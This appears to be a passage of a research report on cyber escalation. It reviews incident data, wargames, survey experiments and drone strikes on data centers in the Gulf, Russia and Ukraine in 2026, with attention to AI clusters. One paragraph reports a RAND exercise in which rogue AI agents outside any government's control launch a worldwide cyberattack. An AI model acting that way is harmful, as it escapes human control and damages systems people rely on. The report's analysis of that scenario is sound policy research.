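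Victims may also show restraint because attacks are secret. A government can ignore an attack that hasn't become public without looking weak, or it can respond secretly. Secret responses would not appear in the datasets, so some of the apparent restraint may be unreported retaliation.

Another explanation for the lack of escalation is that rivals follow unwritten rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* includes deterrence and tacit bargaining among the reasons scholars give. On this view, the United States, Russia and China tolerate a great deal of hacking as long as it doesn't cause the kind of damage an armed attack would. But an article in Lawfare argues that the three governments follow different rules to pursue conflicting aims, and that this is producing a spiral. Even if shared rules exist, a government that expected war within days would have much less reason to obey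 them.

### Cyberattacks before, during and instead of force

The clearest case of a cyberattack replacing force came in June 2019. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved airstrikes in response but then called them off. The Washington Post reported that the United States instead launched a cyberattack on a system that Iran used to plan attacks on tankers. Iran did not visibly retaliate. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish government websites and state-owned banks. Valeriano and Jensen count these attacks as a substitute for riskier military action.

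In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano argue that cyber operations have tended to give great powers such "offramps" from escalation. The Iranian case fits, but Trump had already decided against an attack that would have killed people. The cyberattack may have made his restraint easier to defend, but it is hard to show that the cyberattack caused it. The confrontation also continued. That September, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants, and the US government blamed Iran.

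Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises*, argues that a mild, reversible cyberattack could make a crisis worse. Drawing on Schelling, he writes that a government gains the advantage by leaving its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. An attack that is easy to undo may suggest that the attacker is looking for a way out, which could encourage the opponent to press harder. Fischerkeller thinks this is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders already see the United States as a declining power.

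In May 2019, Israel responded to an attempted cyberattack with an airstrike that destroyed a building during a weekend of heavy fighting with armed groups in Gaza. The Israeli military said that the building housed Hamas's cyber unit and that it had defeated the unit's cyberattack before the strike. Borghard and Lonergan found only one other example of force in response to hacking, the American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015. In both cases the force was limited and the target was not a state.

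The hacking in Gaza happened during a fight in which Israel was already choosing targets, so the case is weak evidence that a cyberattack could start a war. It is better evidence that a building full of hackers becomes another target once fighting has begun. The same could happen to an AI cluster that runs hacking agents.

Cyberattacks came before military force in two Russian invasions. Weeks before Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, hackers took down several Georgian government websites or covered them with pro-Kremlin propaganda (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2022, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*). During the five-day war, Russian hackers controlled important parts of Georgia's internet.

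On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company. Ukraine's military relied on the network for some communications. Western governments later blamed Russia. The attack also cut remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but the alliance did not respond with force.

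The Viasat attack is the closest of these cases to a cyber first strike. Russia must have prepared it in advance, and it was most useful in the opening hours, before Ukrainian units could switch to other systems. But Ukraine was not about to invade Russia, so the attack was not preemptive. There is also no sign that Russia invaded because it feared losing its access to the network. Russian leaders had decided on war and used that access at the start, before it could be lost. Ukraine's forces soon found other ways to communicate, and they held Kyiv.

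Later Russian operations were less impressive. The National Interest's *Digital Storm* reports that cyberattacks became much more frequent during the war but no more severe, and that their targets and methods did not change. In Defense One (2022), Kostyuk and Gartzke found little evidence that Russia intended its cyber operations to support its army, since the operations mainly targeted ordinary Ukrainians. The Lonergans' first reason may explain part of this pattern. Russia had plenty of time to prepare for the first day of the war, but afterwards its hackers had to find new ways into networks while Ukraine and several large technology companies were looking for them.

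As Trinkunas and Lin noted, the United States used cyber tools alongside force in its operations against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. In both cases, it used them to support an operation it had already chosen, against a much weaker enemy that could not do the same in return.

An attack on Poland's energy sector on December 29, 2025, fits none of these patterns. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the security company ESET attributed an attack on a Polish energy company to Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, and identified the code used as DynoWiper, which destroys data. No Russian military attack on Poland followed, and Poland and its NATO allies did not respond with force. Governments will apparently tolerate even destructive code when they don't think a wider attack is coming. If Polish officials had been expecting a Russian invasion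 that week, they might have taken the same code for the start of it.

### Why restraint in peacetime may not last in a crisis

Almost all of these records come from periods when neither side expected war. Scholars commonly define a crisis by a threat to a state's basic values, limited time to respond and an increased chance of military hostilities. Fischerkeller found that none of the cyber disputes in the data published in 2018 by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness met the usual definitions of a crisis. He adds that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

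Scholars of conventional conflict faced the same problem. In their large dataset of military disputes, only 62 percent of the disputes were crises by one definition, and only 23 percent contained a crisis by a stricter one, so they created separate records for crises.

How tightly the data limit the risk of war depends on how many incidents were fair tests of what would happen in a crisis. Suppose that none of the 433 incidents in the newer dataset caused a war. If all of them were fair tests, a rough calculation puts the risk below 1 percent per incident, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If only five were, the risk could be as high as 45 percent. If none were, the data would set no limit.

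The sample also leaves out operations that victims never discovered or disclosed. A government is most likely to conceal an intrusion into the systems that matter most in a war, such as military communications. As RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* notes, no state has suffered a "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack", so the records cannot show how a victim would respond to one.

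More fundamentally, cyber tools could reward moving first even though cyber incidents have rarely escalated. The datasets measure what victims do after an intrusion, usually when both governments want peace. The incentive to strike first depends on what a government would lose by waiting if its rival did attack, which is B − S in the threshold formula. A state that ignored many intrusions in peacetime could still see a large advantage in using its own footholds first once it thought war was coming.

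In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can release pressure in calmer times by giving governments an option short of war, but can be destabilizing in an acute crisis. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) describe one way this could happen between the United States and China, in which a government discovers an intruder in an important network, cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and uses force. This sequence did not occur in any of the cases above, but they do not include a crisis between two great powers.

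The wars in Georgia and Ukraine provide some evidence about how states act when they expect war, because Russia was about to start both. In each, Russia used cyber tools before or as it used force. This supports the idea that using them early has value, but Russia chose both wars for other reasons, so these cases cannot show that cyber tools would tempt a state into a war it would otherwise avoid. In their book, Lonergan and Lonergan also treat war separately from routine competition and international crises, and their chapter on plausible escalation scenarios concerns cyber operations in war.

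Both large datasets also end before AI agents reached their present level of ability. Much of the Lonergans' explanation depends on how slowly people gain access to a difficult target. If agents could do that work in hours, a victim could retaliate during the crisis itself, and exchanges that used to end after one round might continue. But faster access would also reduce the pressure to use existing footholds early.

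## What wargames, surveys and simulations find

Since the incident records contain no crisis between two great powers, researchers have invented such crises and asked people to respond to them. In a wargame, players act as a country's leaders and work out a plan together, sometimes over several hours. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario alone, and the researchers vary its details at random to see whether the answers change. A limitation of both methods is that participants know nobody will die if they choose badly.

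### How American officials used cyber weapons in games

The US Naval War College ran a series of crisis games between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six of these games. Players could use any instrument of national power, and the enemy, the players and the intensity of the crisis varied from game to game.

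In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to attack a network, and they repeatedly said that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". Use-it-or-lose-it pressure should have had the opposite effect, because players who feared losing their access to a network would have used it before conventional strikes began.

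The American teams showed the same restraint when they were the victims. Their fictional enemies launched large cyberattacks, and the organizers removed the usual doubt about who was responsible by telling the players. None of the teams retaliated. One player explained that a cyberattack is "different psychologically".

Schneider offers several possible reasons. American players may have seen no need to start a contest in which their country was unusually exposed, because they could rely on superior conventional forces. They may have treated cyber weapons like nuclear weapons because the same military command had long been responsible for both. Or an attack on a computer may frighten people less than an explosion does. Only the last reason would apply equally to Chinese leaders.

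The sixth game went very differently. The leader of the American team, who was willing to take large risks, used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, before a major conventional offensive. Six games are too few to show how common such leaders are, but a single one can escalate a crisis.

These players were much closer to real decision-makers than most research participants are, so their restraint is worth taking seriously. But too much changed between games to tell which feature caused it. The games also ended in 2016, when the officials playing were less familiar with cyber weapons and AI agents could not yet break into networks on their own.

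### Holding an exploit and having a vulnerability

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a later series of games that repeated the same scenario with 115 teams and changed only the cyber capabilities. The 580 players took part at locations including the Naval War College, several American universities, and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American. Most were senior professionals, but only about one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons, and a similar share in cyber operations.

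Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which disputed a border region with Other State. The two countries had equal economies, conventional forces and nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the region, sent in security forces and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilized its nuclear forces. The organizers told players that Other State was considering using these forces preemptively.

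Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that could get into Other State's nuclear command system and would probably stop it from launching its weapons for a time. Others learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them, so their own system had a vulnerability. A third group had both an exploit and a vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. Nobody knew how long an exploit would stay available or its effects would last.

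| Situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, the probability that all nine would have had one is less than 1 percent. The difference between the teams with only an exploit (21 percent) and those that also had a vulnerability (11 percent) is about three teams, which is too few to show that the vulnerability made nuclear use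 less likely.

The exploit also encouraged other counterforce attacks, meaning attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams that wrote counterforce plans in the second scenario, 20 planned to use the exploit, 19 planned to combine it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned to attack without it. One team intended to disable Other State's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then make it surrender.

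This is close to the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay described, in which hidden access to an enemy's nuclear command offers a brief chance to attack. The threshold formula shows how such access could tempt a government to strike first. In the first case in the earlier table, a government needed to be 80 percent sure of being attacked before striking was the better choice. If an exploit would keep the enemy from retaliating for a few hours, a first strike would do the government less harm, whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Raising F from −40 to −20 and B from −50 to −30, again with invented numbers, cuts the threshold to 40 percent.

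Players trusted the exploit more than they had reason to. The organizers gave the same warnings about its effects as they gave about the vulnerability, yet players tended to emphasize what they could do to Other State and play down what Other State could do to them. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, and many made it central. Some players thought that a cyberattack on nuclear command would be covert and therefore less escalatory than an air strike, but Other State's leaders might not have seen it that way if they suddenly could not launch their weapons during an invasion.

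### Why exposed teams held back

No team's plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about its own command system. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. These results contradict the usual theory, which predicts that teams with a vulnerability would be under the most pressure to attack because they might lose their nuclear weapons by waiting.

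The players' comments suggest a reason. Several doubted that their nuclear weapons would work at all, so they saw little point in trying to use them. A threat to a weapon creates pressure to use it early only if the owner thinks the weapon still works. In the formula, if a vulnerability only made waiting worse, lowering S from −60 to −100, the threshold would fall from 80 to 44 percent. But if the government also expected its own strike to fail, F and B would fall too. With F at −70 and B at −90, the threshold would rise to 88 percent.

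Suppose a navy learns that Chinese hackers may be inside the AI cluster that finds targets for its missiles. If it thinks the system is reliable now but may soon fail, it has a reason to hurry. If it suspects that the hackers have already corrupted the results, it has a reason to wait or go back to older methods.

The vulnerability created a slower danger, because many teams tried to make sure they could still retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or even by automating the launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about this policy. An intruder who only meant to spy on that system could have set off a nuclear war.

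*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated and entangled networks raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. A single cluster that handled most of a country's warning data would be a highly centralized node.

### How far to trust the nuclear game

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit in this game far better than a government could normally expect. They wanted it to be strong enough that a null result would be convincing, because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely affected how people behaved. Instead, the exploit had a large effect. The game is therefore good evidence about what people would do if they believed they had such a tool, but it provides little evidence about how often leaders will believe this.

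Teams also did not face a live opponent. They wrote a plan for each scenario, and the organizers did not work out what would have happened next. A team could plan a cyberattack and an air strike without seeing Other State's missiles launch anyway, which may have made aggressive plans look safer than they were. The scenarios left out allies too, so players had less reason than Golda Meir had in 1973 to worry that they would lose support if they fired first.

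No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, which is reassuring but not conclusive. With fewer than 30 such teams, the true rate of nuclear use could still be about 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which would be an enormous risk in a real nuclear crisis.

Group discussion restrained some players. One who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of the team. This resembles Schelling's point about officials voting on war, except that here the vote lowered the danger. A leader who cannot be overruled might behave more like the risk-taking player at the Naval War College.

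### What the public would support

Survey experiments can reach many more people than wargames, and they can measure whether the public wants revenge, which leaders may worry about. For the Atlantic Council, Jensen and Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. Each respondent advised Green, a fictional country in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and there had been recent crises between them.

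Jensen and Valeriano varied two things at random: whether the crisis involved a cyber incident at the start, and whether the respondent could choose cyber responses. Respondents then recommended that Green de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate. Combining their results for the three countries gives these totals:

| Scenario | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
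| Crisis began with a cyber incident | 45.6% | 43.9% | 10.5% |
| No cyber incident | 45.9% | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| Cyber responses available | 46.0% | 43.5% | 10.4% |
| No cyber responses available | 45.4% | 44.3% | 10.3% |

Cyber incidents barely affected the share of respondents who wanted to escalate. With about 1,500 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of more than two or three percentage points. Nationality mattered much more. Among Russians, 15.8 percent chose to escalate, compared with 9.9 percent of Americans and 5.5 percent of Israelis.

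These results are good evidence against the idea that ordinary people find cyber incidents especially provoking. But they only weakly support Jensen and Valeriano's other conclusion, that cyber tools offer a way out of a crisis. If that were true, fewer people should have escalated when cyber responses were available, but the share who escalated was almost the same.

Cyber options changed what some people chose within each category. In groups of nearly equal size, 110 Americans without cyber options recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 who had them. Some Americans may therefore have chosen a cyber response instead of a military signal. Israelis showed no such pattern. When cyber options were available, the few who wanted to escalate chose limited military strikes more often than expected.

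A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, argues that the claim about de-escalation is an extrapolation, because the study was not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. Each respondent answered only once and never saw how Purple reacted, so the survey could not test this. It also could not test use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because nothing in the scenario made a cyber option likely to disappear.

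In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) surveyed Americans about retaliation for attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were considerably less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack. If that held in a real crisis, an American president would face less public pressure to retaliate for a data center that hackers had disabled than for one that missiles had destroyed, even if both were out of service for the same time.

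In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin tested how support for retaliation changes with the means of attack (code or bombs), the damage, how certain the victim is about who attacked, and when it finds out. How covert the attack was had the largest effect, while the amount of damage had little. A state that sabotaged an AI cluster could therefore benefit more from hiding its role than from limiting the damage.

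The attack would be harder to hide during a crisis. If the cooling at an American cluster suddenly failed while China and the United States were confronting each other over Taiwan, the public would probably blame China whether or not investigators had evidence. Secrecy, which protects an attacker in peacetime, could then endanger a rival that had done nothing.

Public opinion is also only one influence on a president. Advisers would know more about the military situation than survey respondents do and might care more about what the United States would lose by waiting.

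### When officials do not know how good a rival's AI is

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested what happens when officials are unsure about a rival's AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports the experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate.

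The organizers divided the players at random into two groups. The only difference was that one group learned how much Purple used AI in its military and intelligence work. The players did not know that the organizers had already decided Purple would escalate in each round, first with pressure, then with limited missile strikes on the ally, and finally with conventional strikes across the region that also hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

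In the first round, the two groups chose strategies with about the same overall pressure. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options more often, while those who did not know preferred medium-strength options that might test what Purple could do. In later rounds, uncertainty about Purple's AI had no statistically significant effect on how likely players thought nuclear escalation was.

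The clearest difference came after the widespread conventional strikes in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited military strikes, while those who did not know preferred a larger and more decisive conventional response. Some of the latter argued that Green had to escalate to prevent further escalation. Doubt about a rival's AI made players more aggressive only after the war had started. This is some evidence for Arnold's fear that governments will overreact if they cannot observe a rival's AI, but the players were deciding how hard to respond to an attack Purple had already made.

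The experiment was too small to rule out an effect on how crises begin. If the true share preferring an aggressive first move were 30 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other, a test with about 15 people in each group would miss the difference about half the time. The players also discussed their choices within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced many answers.

This game also came closest to testing whether officials would attack data centers. Players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to target: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems or weapons. CSIS describes the data processing part as large data hubs, often close to energy and telecommunications facilities. Players worried that hitting these hubs could kill civilians and look like an attack on Purple's society, which could lead Purple to escalate further.

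Players who knew about Purple's AI were more interested in Purple's processing and decision systems than players who did not, because they hoped to slow Purple down. In discussion, though, they wanted to limit attacks on the data hubs and preferred to deceive the software that helped Purple's leaders understand the crisis. Players who did not know about the AI preferred to attack Purple's weapons, since destroying them would help however good Purple's software was.

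The second choice fits the threshold model, in which destroying missiles protects a government more reliably than destroying the computers that guide them. Some players also noticed that cutting Purple's communications could leave its AI systems with old information and make their advice worse. An attacker who cut off a rival's AI from new information to slow the war might then face leaders who were making decisions based on a false picture of it.

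The players gave their answers in 2023, more than three years ago. They were thinking about data hubs as part of an existing military network, not about a gigawatt site that might soon produce AGI, and they had no large cluster of their own to lose.

### Exercises about a race to AGI

Studying preventive attack requires a different scenario, in which the danger is still to come. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior American officials advising the president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guided the discussion. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help.

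Participants had to judge both claims but could not test either. They disagreed about what would slow the companies down and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favored more aggressive action, even if it required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also more seriously considered options that could help American AI development at the expense of U.S.-China crisis stability.

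Participants who had the same intelligence about a Chinese program favored very different policies. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that preventive pressure depends on whether leaders expect a large and lasting shift in power. Root's model, in which sabotage is the best move in a single round, may not describe real governments, because it assumes that both countries know the payoffs, and American officials in the exercise could not agree among themselves on what the payoffs were.

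The exercise cannot show that belief in a lasting advantage causes aggression, because Predd and colleagues did not assign those beliefs at random. People who are generally suspicious of China may be more likely both to fear a Chinese lead and to favor tough measures. In a stronger test, researchers would tell half the groups that the winner's lead would last ten years and the other half that it would last six months. The participants also represented only one government, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would react to American preparations.

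*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), also in the RAND series, reports on four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents that no government controlled launched a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played the president's most senior national security officials, and the responses they recommended differed according to whom they blamed. The exercise suggests that American officials would have considered quite different responses to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face if they had at first taken it for a Chinese operation.

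RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI to prepare policymakers, company leaders and foreign partners for what AI might do. The simulations can be useful even if their results are poor evidence about war, because officials who have argued over a false alarm in an exercise may be slower to act on one later.

### Crises played by language models

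Researchers have also replaced the human players with AI models. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, discussed in War on the Rocks, models took part in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model had to assess the situation, predict what its opponent would do and then choose an action. Payne called the results "sobering". Some commentators took them as proof that AI would create dangerous new ways for crises to escalate, while others concluded the opposite.

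Such studies concern the advice AI might give a leader. They provide very little evidence about whether exposed data centers would tempt a government to attack, because a model playing a president faces no real consequences and may be repeating what people have written about nuclear war. The results could still matter if governments relied on such advice. A president who asked a model whether to attack a Chinese cluster would want to know whether it tends to recommend force more readily than human advisers do.

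### Where games and records agree

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* noted in 2020 that studies using incident data, surveys and simulations had all found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. Their findings on how victims react agree closely. In the incident data that Valeriano and Jensen studied, victims made no cyber response to about two-thirds of operations. In the Naval War College games, the American teams did not retaliate even after very damaging attacks, and respondents to the three-country survey were no more likely to escalate when a crisis began with a cyber incident. These methods have different weaknesses, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all the results.

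The evidence is less consistent about who uses cyber tools first. American officials in the earlier games waited until the shooting had started, whereas Russia attacked Viasat just before invading Ukraine. Russia had already decided to start a war, while the American players were trying to end a crisis. If this difference explains the contrast, the games may be a good guide to how a cautious defender would act but not to what a determined attacker would do.

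The 2023 nuclear game tested how people would use a powerful exploit of their own, rather than how they would react to an intrusion. Most teams used the exploit in the more dangerous scenario, and many combined it with plans for physical attacks. Incident records could easily miss this behavior.

Records of real cyberattacks also give a reason to doubt the players' judgment, since the effects have usually been limited and brief. Players in the nuclear game wrote plans as if their exploit would work, and the game never showed them a failure. If leaders make the same mistake, the danger of a first strike could depend more on how well they think their cyber tools work than on how well the tools actually work. Rapid progress in AI could make that mistake more likely, because officials who see a new model break into test networks might assume it could do the same to an enemy's most protected systems.

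## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

Players in the CSIS experiment were wary of attacking data hubs, but governments already at war in 2026 showed less restraint. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. The sites were much smaller than the largest American AI clusters, but some trained AI models.

### Iran and Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

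In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian Shahed-136 drones, which fly to a target and explode on impact, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, confirmed both hits and said a third drone had struck near one of its sites in Bahrain and damaged it.

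In *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power, and in some places led to water damage from firefighting. The outages disrupted apps in the UAE and some banking operations.

To Vima's claim that this was the first recorded case of a state deliberately targeting data centers is doubtful. In the first days of the war, American and Israeli strikes also hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported this, citing Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit that tracks airstrikes.

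AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of one or more data centers, so that an accident in one zone does not stop the others. After the first Bahrain zone failed in March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so by April, when a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. Tangermann attributes the April failure to another Iranian drone attack.

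On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes the company as saying it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE, but AWS gave no date for restoring service there. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the Bahrain region will probably be out of service for most of a year.

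On July 21, the Revolutionary Guards also said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, but nobody has confirmed the attack. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that there was no independent verification, and Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim. Some later articles treated the strike as a fact. Even if the strike took place, it did not cause the outage in Bahrain, which had begun in April.

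### Iran's reasons and threats

The Guards said the sites they hit in March supported American military and intelligence networks. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that they said they attacked Bahrain because Amazon supports the US military. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, so the claim is plausible, but there is no public evidence that these buildings did military work or that losing them slowed American operations. When fighting resumed in July, with Amazon's Bahrain cloud region still down, American forces struck Iran on ten consecutive nights.

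At first it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon. Al-Eqtisadiah cites an estimate by the research firm DC Byte that companies have built or are developing about 230 data centers in six Gulf states, of which Amazon fully owns only a few. If Amazon owned ten and the drones had hit three of the 230 at random, the chance that all three would be Amazon's would have been less than one in ten thousand. This is only a rough check, since many of the 230 were unfinished and hits on smaller companies may have gone unreported. But the result fits the view of DC Byte's founder, Ed Galvin, who thinks the choice was no coincidence because Amazon was an easier target than its American competitors, which mostly rent space in buildings that local companies run.

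Iran also threatened sites it had not hit. Early in the war, the Guards published a list of 29 technology facilities in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the defense software company Palantir, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), which cites CNN. In April, they threatened a range of American technology companies, including Apple. Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, Al Jazeera reported on October 13.

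### The threat to Stargate UAE

The most important AI project that Iran threatened is Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt campus on ten square miles. OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco joined as partners in May 2025. At full size, it would have about four times the power of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch's directory.

After the attacks on Amazon, the UAE began to reconsider the plan. BolNews, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the government might spread the facilities across the country, put some of them underground, use blast-resistant concrete and install interceptors against drones and missiles. These options were still under discussion in September.

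More than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tom's Hardware. The war may be one reason, though a project of this size could also stall over money, chips or export rules. Insurance has also become more expensive, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the Gulf to remain risky for data centers even after the war ends. Iran may therefore have slowed AI development in the UAE more by frightening investors than by destroying equipment.

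### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years before data centers became regular targets. Ukrainian officials said a Russian strike on September 23, 2026, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Russian attacks in late September damaged at least six data centers and hit two large telecommunications companies.

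Russia's Defense Ministry said the Ukrainian military used the sites. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, lists the ministry's claims. In September, the ministry said one Kyiv data center processed intelligence, another was a major exchange point for the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's internet traffic, and a third handled international communications for the security services. In early October, it made a similar claim about a data center it linked to a bank. In the most recent strike CNews lists, on the night of December 2, Russian drones attacked a data center in Dnipro that the ministry said handled intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage was unknown.

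The Ukrainian military may well have used some of these buildings, as it uses other commercial networks. But the ministry has an obvious reason to claim this, because attacking a data center with no military use would be unlawful. The effects that outsiders confirmed were mostly civilian, including interruptions to television broadcasts and home internet service.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

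In October, Ukraine attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's most widely used search engine and many of the country's taxi, shopping and cloud services. On October 8, drones hit its data center in Sasovo. The next day, they hit its 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as the country's largest. On October 11, they hit a third data center, in Vladimir. Two of the three shut down completely.

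On October 14, Ukraine hit a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which planned to use it as its AI hub. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the site was still under construction, which may be why the attack, according to a Sberbank executive, did not affect the bank's services. Four days later, drones hit a data center in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. By November, the strikes had reached sites in six regions, including a data center linked to the Federal Tax Service, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*.

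Russians lost access to payments, taxis, email and food deliveries, and some courts had to postpone hearings. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, though the company did not disclose how many the attacks affected. Yandex restored most of its main cloud services within days using its other data centers. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the company had practiced for the loss of one of its six sites but not for the loss of three in four days. Yandex also arranged for competitors, including VK Cloud, to take some of its customers. VK Cloud belongs to the same company as VKontakte, whose data center Ukraine hit about a week later.

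Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian bots on social media. The Tom's Hardware article *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that the internet company Cloudflare disagreed and found that the traffic had moved to other hosts.

### The effect on Russian AI

Ukraine hit the data centers that house all three of Yandex's supercomputers for developing AI models, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. The most powerful, in Sasovo, once ranked 19th in the world. All three run on A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Sanctions now make these chips hard for Russia to replace.

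Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers survived. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings, and Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, thinks fire and soot probably ruined much of the equipment. But Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, citing Politico, quotes security researcher Oleg Shakirov as saying that "nobody really knows" how great the damage is. Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months or years.

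The strikes had little effect on the global AI race. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 uses for computing alone. Any model Yandex was training when the drones arrived was not a frontier model. No attack on a data center in 2026 is known to have stopped a frontier training run.

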